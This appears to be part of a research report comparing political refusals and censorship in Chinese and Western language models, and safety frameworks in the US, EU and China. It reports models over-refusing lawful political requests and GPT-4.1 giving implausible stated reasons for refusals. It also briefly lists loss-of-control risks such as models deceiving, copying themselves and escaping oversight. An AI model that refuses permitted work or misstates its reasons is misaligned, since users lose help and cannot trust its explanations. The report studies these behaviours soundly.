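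A developer's filter can still apply when people use a model through an American platform. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that sensitive questions sent to Qwen3 Max through OpenRouter returned errors, apparently because a server blocked the questions before they reached the model.

### What derived models inherit

According to Liu and colleagues, restrictions in the weights also carry over to retrained versions of a model. But further training can weaken a restriction or remove it. Naseh and colleagues tested several of R1's relatives on the roughly 10,000 English prompts that R1 would not properly answer:

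| Model | Relation to R1 | Prompts restricted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | The original | 100 percent, because the researchers chose the prompts for this |
| DeepSeek-V3, on Microsoft's cloud | General model that contributed to R1's training | 13.4 percent |
| Six smaller DeepSeek models | Qwen and Llama models trained on R1's output | 0.15 to 0.30 percent |
| R1-1776 | R1 retrained by the American company Perplexity | None |

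Perplexity made R1-1776 by training R1 on factual answers to 40,000 prompts about some 300 censored topics. Perplexity's own test gave the same result. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* reports that the retrained model censored none of 1,000 prompts, while the original censored about 85 percent. In that test DeepSeek-V3 censored about 73 percent, far more than the 13.4 percent in the table. Naseh and colleagues chose their prompts based on R1's behaviour, not V3's, so their figure probably understates how much V3 censors.

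Removing refusals does not guarantee accurate answers. R1-1776 described the activist Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. Naseh and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to check this claim, and it labelled the claim false. Some "decensored" models may also keep part of the restriction. Casademunt and colleagues cite *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* as evidence that such models still refuse in line with the Party's positions.

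DeepSeek made the six smaller models in the table by distillation, which means training one model on another's output. It used about 800,000 samples, and the low rates suggest that few of them were political refusals or stock answers. If DeepSeek had included more, the models would probably have learned them, since 30 examples were enough in the Taiwan experiment.

The low rates may also understate what the smaller models inherited, because the test covered only refusals and stock answers in English. When Frank put 32 questions in Chinese to a distilled R1 model built on Qwen, reviewers found Party propaganda in 78 percent of the answers. The figure for an ordinary Qwen model was 94 percent, so the slant may have come from Qwen rather than R1. Casademunt and colleagues found that a distilled R1 model built on Meta's Llama gave false answers much less often than R1 did, which suggests that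 the choice of base model matters.

Ordinary retraining can unintentionally change a model's political restrictions. Casademunt and colleagues trained restricted Qwen3 models on a standard set of everyday questions and answers, and the models became more truthful about sensitive Chinese subjects. They became less truthful when trained on DeepSeek's answers to the same questions. A company that adapts a Chinese model for customer service could shift the model's political answers in either direction, depending partly on which model wrote the training examples.

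Slant can be harder to remove than refusals. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) found that models that users had altered to stop refusing were still biased about Taiwan, and that the bias depended on whether the question was in simplified characters, which mainland China uses, or traditional ones, which Taiwan uses. Some of this bias may come from pre-training, because a model learns the mainland's views largely from text in simplified characters. If so, training a model not to refuse would leave much of the bias in place.

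American models can also learn from text generated by Chinese models. According to the same paper, NVIDIA, the American chipmaker, lists data generated with Chinese developers' models among the post-training material for one of its own models. This does not show that the model inherited any political restriction, but NVIDIA tested it for unwanted bias only in English, so the tests could have missed a slant that appears in Chinese.

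## What tests of political questions have found

In most tests, Chinese-developed models refuse to discuss sensitive Chinese subjects far more often than American and European models do. The gap varies widely among Chinese-developed models, and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 shows almost none. American models also refuse lawful political requests, on subjects such as abortion and Gaza, and some become more cautious when a request concerns China. Most of these tests used hosted services, so the results can reflect the services' filters as well as restrictions in the models' weights.

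### 145 questions about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. They tested three Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot) and four American ones in 2023, and a DeepSeek model and OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025. These models are now old, so the results provide little evidence of the size of the gap today.

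Pan and Xu wrote questions that each asked the model to describe a person, event, law or organisation. They took the subjects from events that China had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. They generally asked each question in 100 separate conversations because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

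When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time. Pan and Xu counted an answer as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I am unable". That rule misses longer deflections, like DeepSeek-R1's patriotic declarations about Taiwan.

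Pan and Xu's second measure covers some of what the first one misses. It counts an answer as "completely inaccurate" if it leaves out the key facts. One Chinese model claimed there was no official information showing that Wei Jingsheng is a democracy activist. Another answer described internet regulation without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. A third described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

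About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers and 18 percent of Ernie Bot's were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 11 percent for OpenAI's models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at 8 to 9 percent, were no worse than the American models, although BaiChuan may have made fewer errors partly because it refused so many questions. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter, but according to Pan and Xu's figures, much of the difference that remains after excluding refusals comes from GPT-4o, which wrote far longer answers than any other model.

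Weak models might also give short or wrong answers for reasons unrelated to politics. To check this, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive subjects, which people in China can read about on the search engine Baidu. The subjects included Xi Jinping, the 1911 Revolution, the Charity Law and George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The difference in refusals was much smaller on these subjects. BaiChuan refused most often on democratic movements, then on ethnic issues, and rarely on Chinese leaders and policies.

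The language of the question mattered less than the origin of the model. All the models tended to refuse more in Chinese than in English, but the Chinese models still refused much more than the American ones in English. Chinese training text is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. Of the four Chinese models, ChatGLM refused least and was the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. Pan and Xu call this suggestive, but note that ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain it and that their comparison can't establish that regulation caused the gap.

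Some refusals had no obvious political purpose. For example, DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

### The same request set in different countries

A model that refuses to help with a protest in Shanghai may be avoiding Chinese politics, or it may refuse to help with protests anywhere. To find out which, Liu and colleagues changed only the place named in each request. They tested four American models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), four Chinese models (ByteDance's Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), and two small open-weight models, one from each country.

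In one request, an ordinary citizen asks for help organising a peaceful, lawful sit-in against the government's rules on campus speech. One version is set in Chongqing and Changsha, another in Boston and Denver, and a third in the invented towns of Mapleton and Springdale. Half of Liu and colleagues' requests were about organising other people, for example in a strike or a petition drive, and half were about writing an essay or opinion piece alone. Half supported the government's policy and half opposed it. The study covered 18 policies, with 216 political requests in English in total.

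| Share of requests refused | Four Chinese models | Four American models | Two small open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1 percent | 22.9 percent | 36.8 percent |
| Set in another real country | 24.0 percent | 0.0 percent | 22.2 percent |
| Set in a fictional place | 28.5 percent | 0.3 percent | 22.2 percent |
| Organising other people | 59.7 percent | 15.0 percent | 48.6 percent |
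| Writing alone | 32.6 percent | 0.5 percent | 5.6 percent |

The Chinese models' refusal rate was 62 percentage points higher when a request was set in China than when it was set abroad. Fictional places had almost the same effect as foreign ones, so the models were reacting to China and not just to a named location. Kimi, for instance, gave a practical plan for a petition in Canada but referred the user to official channels for one in Chinese cities.

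Earlier research on Chinese social media had found that censors often tolerate criticism of the government but remove posts that could bring people together, even in support of the government. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Chinese models, where organising others raised refusals by 27 points and opposing the government raised them by 15. The models refused 53.7 percent of requests to organise in support of the government, but only 41.7 percent of requests to write something against it. Organising a non-political community activity raised refusals by only 8 points.

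A refusal rate of nearly 42 percent for solitary criticism is still high, and the models were not mistaking it for organising. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of helping with them, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled 95 percent of the solitary criticism as unrelated to organising. Doubao usually refused even to classify requests about political organising in China. The developers may have set the limits broadly because answering a forbidden request harms them more than refusing a permitted one, but Liu and colleagues could not test that explanation against others, such as the influence of the training data.

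The averages also hide large differences among the Chinese models:

| Model | Refused, set in China | Refused, set abroad | Effect of organising others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6 percent | 61.1 percent | +49 points |
| DeepSeek | 90.3 percent | 11.1 percent | −2 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7 percent | 11.1 percent | +19 points |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8 percent | 12.5 percent | +42 points |

DeepSeek reacted strongly to requests about China but treated those involving essays and protests alike, so "collective action" poorly describes what it restricts. The term fits Doubao and Qwen well. Doubao also refused most requests about other countries.

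The American models were also more cautious about China. Nearly all the requests they refused were for help organising people there. Judging from the figures, they refused about 45 percent of those requests, but they almost never refused to help organise the same activity elsewhere. Unlike the Chinese models, they were much more likely to refuse if the organising opposed the government. They may have learned to treat protest in China as dangerous for the user, but the experiment does not show why they refused.

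Liu and colleagues separately compared how the models respond to plainly harmful requests, such as help with rigging an election or suppressing an opposition movement. Refusing these requests protects citizens, so a high refusal rate means something different here. The Chinese models refused 88.8 percent of the political requests and the American models 64.7 percent. On equally severe non-political requests, such as help with computer intrusion, the figures were 100 and 94.3 percent. The gap between the two groups was 18.4 percentage points wider for political requests.

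That difference could easily be due to chance. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four, about a quarter produce a difference at least as large. The difference also disappears if two of the American models, Gemini and GPT-4o, are left out. Gemini refused only 20.7 percent of the harmful political requests, while GPT-5.5 and Claude refused almost 90 percent, about as many as Qwen and Kimi.

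### Deflection in Chinese

When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese with the four Chinese models, 23 percent of the answers to political requests deflected the request or were heavily hedged, compared with 2 percent in English. A test that counted only refusals would capture most of these models' restrictions in English but miss many of them in Chinese.

The effect of organising others was almost the same in both languages, at 29 points in Chinese and 27 in English. The effect of setting a request in China was much smaller in Chinese, at 18 points compared with 62 in English. Counting deflections as failures to help raised the Chinese figure to 32 points, so deflection accounts for only part of the difference between the languages.

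Two AI models judged whether each answer was a refusal. People checked a sample of 480 answers and agreed closely with the AI judges, but the Chinese-language results relied on preliminary AI labels. The 23 percent figure is therefore less certain than the English results, although labeling errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

### Separating censorship from caution

A model that avoids politics altogether, or avoids one country's sensitive subjects, can look responsible because it also refuses to write propaganda. This problem arose in *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models would write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed sources. Kimi K3 repeated such claims in 25 percent of its answers, far less often than any OpenAI or Google model.

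To find out why, Quelle and colleagues gave 19 models two further sets of 50 claims. One set was harmless, such as the fact that France hosted the 2024 Olympics. The other was factually grounded but critical of China, such as the statement that the Chinese military violently suppressed the 1989 protests. They asked for each post in four ways, which made 200 requests per set. A post counted only if it kept the claim at full strength. Some of the results were:

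| Model | Developer's country | Harmless claims | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 96 percent | 18 percent |
| Kimi K3 | China | 88 percent | 24 percent |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 96 percent | 41 percent |
| GLM 5.2 | China | 99 percent | 92 percent |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | United States | 70 percent | 55 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | United States | 95 percent | 77 percent |
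| Claude Opus 5 | United States | 70 percent | 83 percent |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | United States | 98 percent | 90 percent |
| Ministral 3B | France | 95 percent | 94 percent |

Both DeepSeek models and Kimi K3 wrote nearly all the harmless posts but avoided most of those critical of China. General caution can't explain a difference of 55 to 78 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 was cautious about both sets, partly because it added advice about journalism that weakened the posts. Claude Opus 5 wrote more of the posts critical of China than of the harmless ones.

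GLM 5.2 dropped by 7 points, less than any of the five OpenAI models, which dropped by 12 to 18. Its developer, Z.ai, must follow the same rules in China as DeepSeek and Moonshot, so the result shows that a Chinese company can release a model that states these claims readily, at least in English. GLM may still have political restrictions, since an older Z.ai model answered sensitive questions accurately in English but refused some of them in Chinese.

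Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of the 200 requests for Kimi to write posts critical of China. Even if Kimi had written all 55 posts, it would have complied with only about half of the requests, so the filter accounts for less than half of the drop in compliance.

The two sets of claims differ in how contentious they are, as well as in their attitude to China. A post about mass detention is more contentious than one about the Olympics, and a cautious model might soften it whichever country it concerned. This may account for some of the drop in OpenAI's models. Quelle and colleagues did not include a third set of claims, critical of the United States or France and equally well supported, which would have shown how much of the drop it explains.

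*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far DeepSeek-R1's answers depart from those of a group of mostly Western models. The tests used 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China and 100 on subjects sensitive in the United States. R1's answers stood out on the Chinese subjects but not on the American ones. The method can't detect a bias that all the Western models share, because their answers are the standard of comparison.

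### Refusals in American models

American models refuse some political content that is neither illegal nor false. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), Dai, Lurie and colleagues asked OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues every two weeks in the summer of 2025. Wikipedia's neutral tone made the models less likely to refuse a page because of its wording rather than its subject.

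Refusals were rare overall, from 1.2 percent for GPT-5 to 3.9 percent for GPT-4.1. On subjects sensitive in China, DeepSeek refused 30.9 percent of the pages, compared with 4.9 percent for GPT-4.1 and 0.4 percent for GPT-5. GPT-4.1 refused pages about American political figures more than any other category, with Joe Biden first, followed by Donald Trump and Kamala Harris.

GPT-4.1's stated reasons for refusing were not always believable. About 70 percent of its refusals cited the length of the text, including its refusal to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs, yet it repeated longer pages more than 380 times. GPT-5's refusals more often cited the risk of defamation or of spreading unverified claims. For example, it refused to repeat a page on the "Weinstein effect", the wave of sexual misconduct allegations that followed those against the film producer Harvey Weinstein. These allegations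 were already on Wikipedia, though concern about defamation is understandable because people in the United States have sued OpenAI over false accusations.

OpenAI's models also changed over time without any announcement. In late August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5 began refusing two pages on abortion, and the stated reason was that they contained dangerous medical details. GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion rose a few days later. To check whether this was random variation, Dai and colleagues repeated the test on the main abortion page 100 more times with GPT-4.1. It openly refused 88 times and avoided the request the other 12.

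Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion pills on 3 September, and Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have been responding to the debate. The evidence is weak. Only a few pages were involved, GPT-5's refusals began before the vote, and a change to OpenAI's rules on medical advice could have had the same effect. The episode does show that the results of a single test can go out of date within weeks.

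OpenAI's models were less consistent than DeepSeek's. In 173 cases, GPT-4.1 sometimes repeated a page and sometimes refused to, while DeepSeek did this in only 7 cases in English and 3 in Chinese. DeepSeek often returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of a written refusal, which suggests a service-side filter. A fixed filter would also explain why DeepSeek's decisions were consistent.

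For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about posts on its platforms, tested ten models, most of them American. It asked the models, which came from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. They refused 14 percent of requests about countries that protect political speech and 34 percent of requests about countries that restrict it. According to Suzor's *An Export We Don't Want*, the first group was Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the second was Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey.

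The Board sent its requests from Australia, where such criticism is legal, and used models hosted mainly in the United States. Even so, Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy when it refused to write a flyer criticising the king. Some models responded that they had a general policy against criticising named leaders such as Xi Jinping, but wrote the same kind of flyer about Trump or King Charles III.

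The Oversight Board warns that a model's explanation is not reliable evidence of why it refused. The Board's averages also include DeepSeek, so they do not measure American models alone. But Liu and colleagues found that the American models they tested refused 45 percent of organising requests about China. Together, these results suggest that a user in a free country may get less help from an American model when the target is an authoritarian government. When the models advised against protesting in restrictive countries, they often cited danger to the protester. That danger may be a good reason to add a warning for someone in Bangkok, but it is a poor reason to refuse to write a poem for someone in Sydney.

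### Elections, hate speech and other disputed subjects

American and European chatbots used to refuse far more often. *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, a February 2024 report by the think tank The Future of Free Speech, found that most of the chatbots it tested refused more than 40 percent of requests for controversial but lawful arguments. Some would argue one side of an issue but not the other.

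The Future of Free Speech (2025) later sent each of eight models 64 lawful but controversial prompts on subjects such as elections, human rights and misinformation. Refusals had fallen since 2024. The models from xAI, Meta and Mistral were the most open, while Alibaba's Qwen3 was "uniquely restrictive on sensitive issues". The researchers used Qwen3 through Google's cloud, so the filter on Alibaba's own service probably did not cause this restrictiveness.

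The same report ranked xAI's Grok 4 first for its "free-speech culture" and put Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 last. The ranking also counts company policies and transparency, so a low-ranked model does not necessarily refuse often. Unlike DeepSeek, the other seven models were more willing to write an abstract argument than a social media post on the same subject.

Newer American models still differ widely in how often they refuse to write about disputed subjects. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested how models write about American political issues when the prompt includes a short biography of the user. Claude Haiku 5.5 initially refused 17.9 percent of these prompts and GPT-6 Luna 2.4 percent. Llama 3.1 8B, an older open-weight model from Meta, refused 29.7 percent. The two Llama models in the test refused mostly on Gaza, Indigenous rights, abortion and Ukraine, and rarely on climate, healthcare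 and gun control. Their refusal rates also varied by 8 to 17 percentage points with the user's stated ideology or race.

Models can also refuse unevenly on questions about elections. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) tested predictions about the 2024 US presidential candidates and found that Claude 3 Haiku refused to make them about Kamala Harris but made them about Donald Trump. The refusals often gave avoiding partisan predictions as the reason, which should have applied to both candidates. The model is old, and the difference may come from small details of the prompts, so this is not good evidence that Anthropic favoured either side.

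Refusing a request because it involves hate speech can work against the purpose of the rule against such speech. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) describes asking nine models to rewrite hateful or abusive texts so that they were no longer offensive, a task a content moderator might give a model. The models often refused because the text contained slurs or named a social group. Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, had the lowest refusal rate of the nine on one collection of texts, 3.7 percent, and the highest on another that named social groups much more often, 32.5 percent.

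Refusals can hide bias, but so can a high answer rate, since a model that answers every question may still be biased. *Beyond Western Politics* (2025) classified more than 91 percent of the responses from each of six leading models as showing partisan bias. Neutral prompts produced more bias than prompts designed to provoke it. Because all six models scored so badly, the measure is of little use for comparing them, and its threshold for bias may be too low. Refusal rates also miss answers that repeat a government's narrative, which CAISI has tested for separately.

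There is less evidence on Europe. Mistral is the only European developer in these tests, and none of the tests focuses on speech that European law restricts but American law allows, such as Holocaust denial. They therefore can't show whether European rules make a model more cautious on the subjects those rules cover.

### Conflicting results and differences within countries

The tests gave different results on the effect of language. Pan and Xu found more refusals in Chinese than in English, but Dai and colleagues found almost no difference for DeepSeek, which refused 31.4 percent of the sensitive pages in English and 30.5 percent in Chinese. Liu and colleagues found that setting a request in China made less difference when the request was written in Chinese than when it was written in English. These results may be compatible, because the tests used different tasks (answering a question,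 repeating a page and organising a petition), and a keyword filter could affect one task much more than another.

The studies also disagree about copies of DeepSeek-R1 that run outside DeepSeek's service. Naseh and colleagues found that R1 still withheld answers when run locally. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* reports that a copy hosted on Amazon's cloud answered questions about China much as Western models did. Amazon's service may have used different instructions or settings, or the two groups may have asked questions that R1 treats differently. Naseh and colleagues' result is better evidence about the model's weights because they controlled the machine it ran on. The Amazon result is more relevant to a business that plans to use R1 through that service.

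Models from the same country, and even the same company, can differ more than the national averages do. *Poli-Bias* (2026) measured refusals on questions about international conflicts among seven open-weight models:

| Model | Developer's country | Fully refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | China | 22.2 percent |
| GPT-OSS-120B | United States | 21.1 percent |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | China | 20.3 percent |
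| Qwen3.5-397B | China | 10.6 percent |
| GPT-OSS-20B | United States | 0.7 percent |
| Gemma-4-31B | United States | 0.7 percent |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | France | 0.0 percent |

The three Chinese models refused more often on average than the three American ones. But GPT-OSS-120B refused twice as often as the larger Qwen model, and about 30 times as often as the smaller GPT-OSS model, which OpenAI also made. The Qwen models also partly refused some of the remaining questions, which the other models never did. Each question came in two versions, and Qwen3.5-122B refused one version but not the other in 18 percent of pairs, compared with about 4 percent for GPT-OSS-120B.

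The results of Chinese and American models overlap even on subjects that China censors. In Quelle and colleagues' test, the Chinese models complied with 18 to 92 percent of requests critical of China, and the American models with 55 to 97 percent. A newsroom that needs a model to write accurately about Xinjiang would have done badly with DeepSeek V4 Flash, but better with GLM 5.2 than with most of the American models tested.

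## Safety frameworks for the most capable models in the three regimes

Safety frameworks deal with severe harms that a model could make possible, such as an attack on a power grid or an epidemic caused by an engineered virus, whereas content rules limit what a model may tell its user. A framework sets out the risks, how to test for them, the level at which each becomes unacceptable, and what happens if a risk reaches that level. American companies wrote the first frameworks voluntarily, and California and the EU have since made parts of them compulsory. China has national guidance and company pledges, but no law that requires developers to write a framework.

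### From a named risk to a decision on release

If a developer worries that its next model could help people break into computer systems, it first works out who would attack, what they cannot do today, and what the model would add. It then sets a threshold, usually a capability, such as being able to find an unknown flaw in well-defended software and exploit it without human help.

Testers then give the model tasks of increasing difficulty. They have to use good tools and prompts, because a careless test makes a model look weaker than it is. They also test during training, since a thief could steal a dangerous model before its release.

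If the model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards. It can train the model to refuse, filter requests, check the identity of customers who want help with security work, and protect the weights against theft. Someone must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, sets out these steps for an imaginary developer in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025).

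The process can fail even if everyone follows it. A threshold may be so vague that nobody can tell when a model has crossed it, and the people who decide whether to release a model usually work for the company that wants to sell it. Several common safeguards depend on a hosted service, so the release decision matters more for an open-weight model.

### What the American companies have promised

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each has two thresholds. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level could open up new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards while it is still in development. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence,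 and the company's leadership decides. Other forms of loss of control, such as a model copying itself to other machines, are research topics without firm thresholds.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had its clearest effect on biological risk. In May 2025 the company applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training make a biological or similar weapon. Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. The February 2026 version no longer makes that promise unconditionally, but it adds regular risk reports and published safety goals. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

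Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels". *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced an expansion of the list of risks. The next version, 3.1, released in April 2026, merges two risks related to loss of control: models that act against their developers' intentions, and models that speed up AI research. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, welcomes the framework's new capability levels and stricter security standard. But it finds the new section on governance thin and objects that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little outside accountability.

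### California, New York and the federal government

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turned some of these promises into legal duties. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, but most of its duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, the use of outside evaluators, and risks from models used only internally. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of their risk assessment.

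SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of a few forms, including expert-level help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, and a model evading the control of its developer or user.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

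SB 53 mainly makes it harder for companies to abandon public promises quietly. California cannot use the law to block a release. The law also does not set the thresholds, so a company could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

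Federal law has no equivalent. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The *AI Governance Handbook* lists the order that replaced it, Executive Order 14179, alongside an AI Action Plan and the December 2025 order against state AI laws. CAISI tests models with developers' cooperation but does not license them. The FRONTIER Act could replace the states' transparency duties with federal ones if Congress passes it.

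### The EU's duties and the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The Act has no revenue threshold. The maker must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

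These duties are binding, but the Act describes them in a few lines. The details are in the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes a system of assessments before a model reaches the market and monitoring afterwards. A company can show that it complies with the Act by using the Code or by other means.

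Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code's definition of loss of control covers models that deceive people, copy themselves, resist changes to their goals or escape oversight. For biological weapons, the test is whether a model makes an attack much easier for malicious actors or much more damaging.

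Companies still set their own levels of acceptable risk, but they must define them in advance, allow a safety margin, and base decisions about development and release on whether the risk is acceptable. They must also name who is responsible for systemic risk throughout the organisation, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) notes in comparing the Code with companies' frameworks. Before release, a signatory sends the AI Office a detailed report on the model. It must normally also use independent evaluators, unless it searches early and finds nobody qualified. Signatories need to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risk.

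The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the list. Companies that don't sign have the same duties under the Act if they offer such a model in the EU.

A company that serves both California and the EU can satisfy SB 53 and the Code with one framework, so it has reason to follow the stricter standard on each point. Californians may therefore benefit from some of the EU's requirements. METR (2025) revised its example framework to mark which passages come from SB 53, which from the Code and which from neither.

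### TC260's framework from version 1.0 to 3.0

TC260, the committee that issued the content tests for chatbots, also issued China's AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework is advice for developers, service providers, users and officials, and covers risks ranging from biased data to weapons. A developer could not use it to decide whether to release a particular model, as OpenAI does with its own framework.

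TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) already warned that AI could help non-experts design and make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also treated loss of control as a future ethical risk, in which AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to take power from humans.

Version 2.0, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of the framework's general principles. It also added a category of secondary risks, such as damage to employment, and a set of principles for trustworthy AI. It was more specific about the cause of risks from biological and other weapons: models absorb relevant knowledge in training, and extremists could retrieve it if developers do not control access.

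TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) appeared on 14 September 2026. Its preface says that AI is moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that cyberattacks are becoming more automated and larger in scale. It also says that AI is beginning to improve itself, and calls for vigilance about whether its development could outpace people's ability to predict and control it. One appendix covers managing the risks of AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, and another gives principles for grading risks by severity. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) notes that the CAC's latest framework recognises AI-related biological risks as well as loss of control.

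TC260 wrote version 3.0 under the CAC's guidance, with help from research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released* (2026). The framework is still not law, but Wen Yuheng, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, argues in Huaqiao Wang's interview *AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again!* (2026) that regulators can measure companies against it when supervising them. Wen adds that companies can win users' trust by following it.

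China seems to have deliberately chosen guidance over law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC has become cautious about new binding rules since it regulated generative AI, and keeps its influence through TC260's annual updates. China also revised its Cybersecurity Law to mention AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that the revision created no new obligations for developers.

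### How much weight Beijing gives to catastrophic risk

Official concern in China about losing control of AI has grown faster than the duties placed on developers. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Some readers took the warning as the journal's own view. The article did not call for slower development.

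Other official sources give the danger less weight. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged loss of control but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. The newsletter also notes that China's white paper on arms control discussed AI and dual-use chemicals, but not AI-assisted biological weapons or cyberattacks.

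In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk. It began with political security, including the danger that a fake video of a senior leader could set off unrest. Lee concludes that the Chinese officials and researchers who work on catastrophic risk have far less institutional power than those responsible for security and industry. On this account, a Chinese developer worries more about breaking the content rules, which could put it out of business, than about a future capability threshold.

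That account fits the rules described so far. The CAC tests political answers against pass marks before launch, but no Chinese law sets a pass mark for help with biological weapons. These priorities could change quickly, since Beijing can turn guidance into requirements without a long legislative process. TC260's first document on chatbot tests became a national standard in little more than a year.

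### The companies' pledge and the Shanghai framework

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a pledge from the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, test models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and support research on the safety of advanced AI. Most of these promises could apply to any AI product. The pledge sets no specific threshold for the risk of loss of control or biological weapons at which a company must hold a model back.

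The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, require each signatory to publish a framework that states the level at which a risk becomes intolerable. Lee notes that Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original signatories. By November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's comparison listed a framework for each of five American companies but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. DeepSeek published a risk-management policy about a year later, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026).

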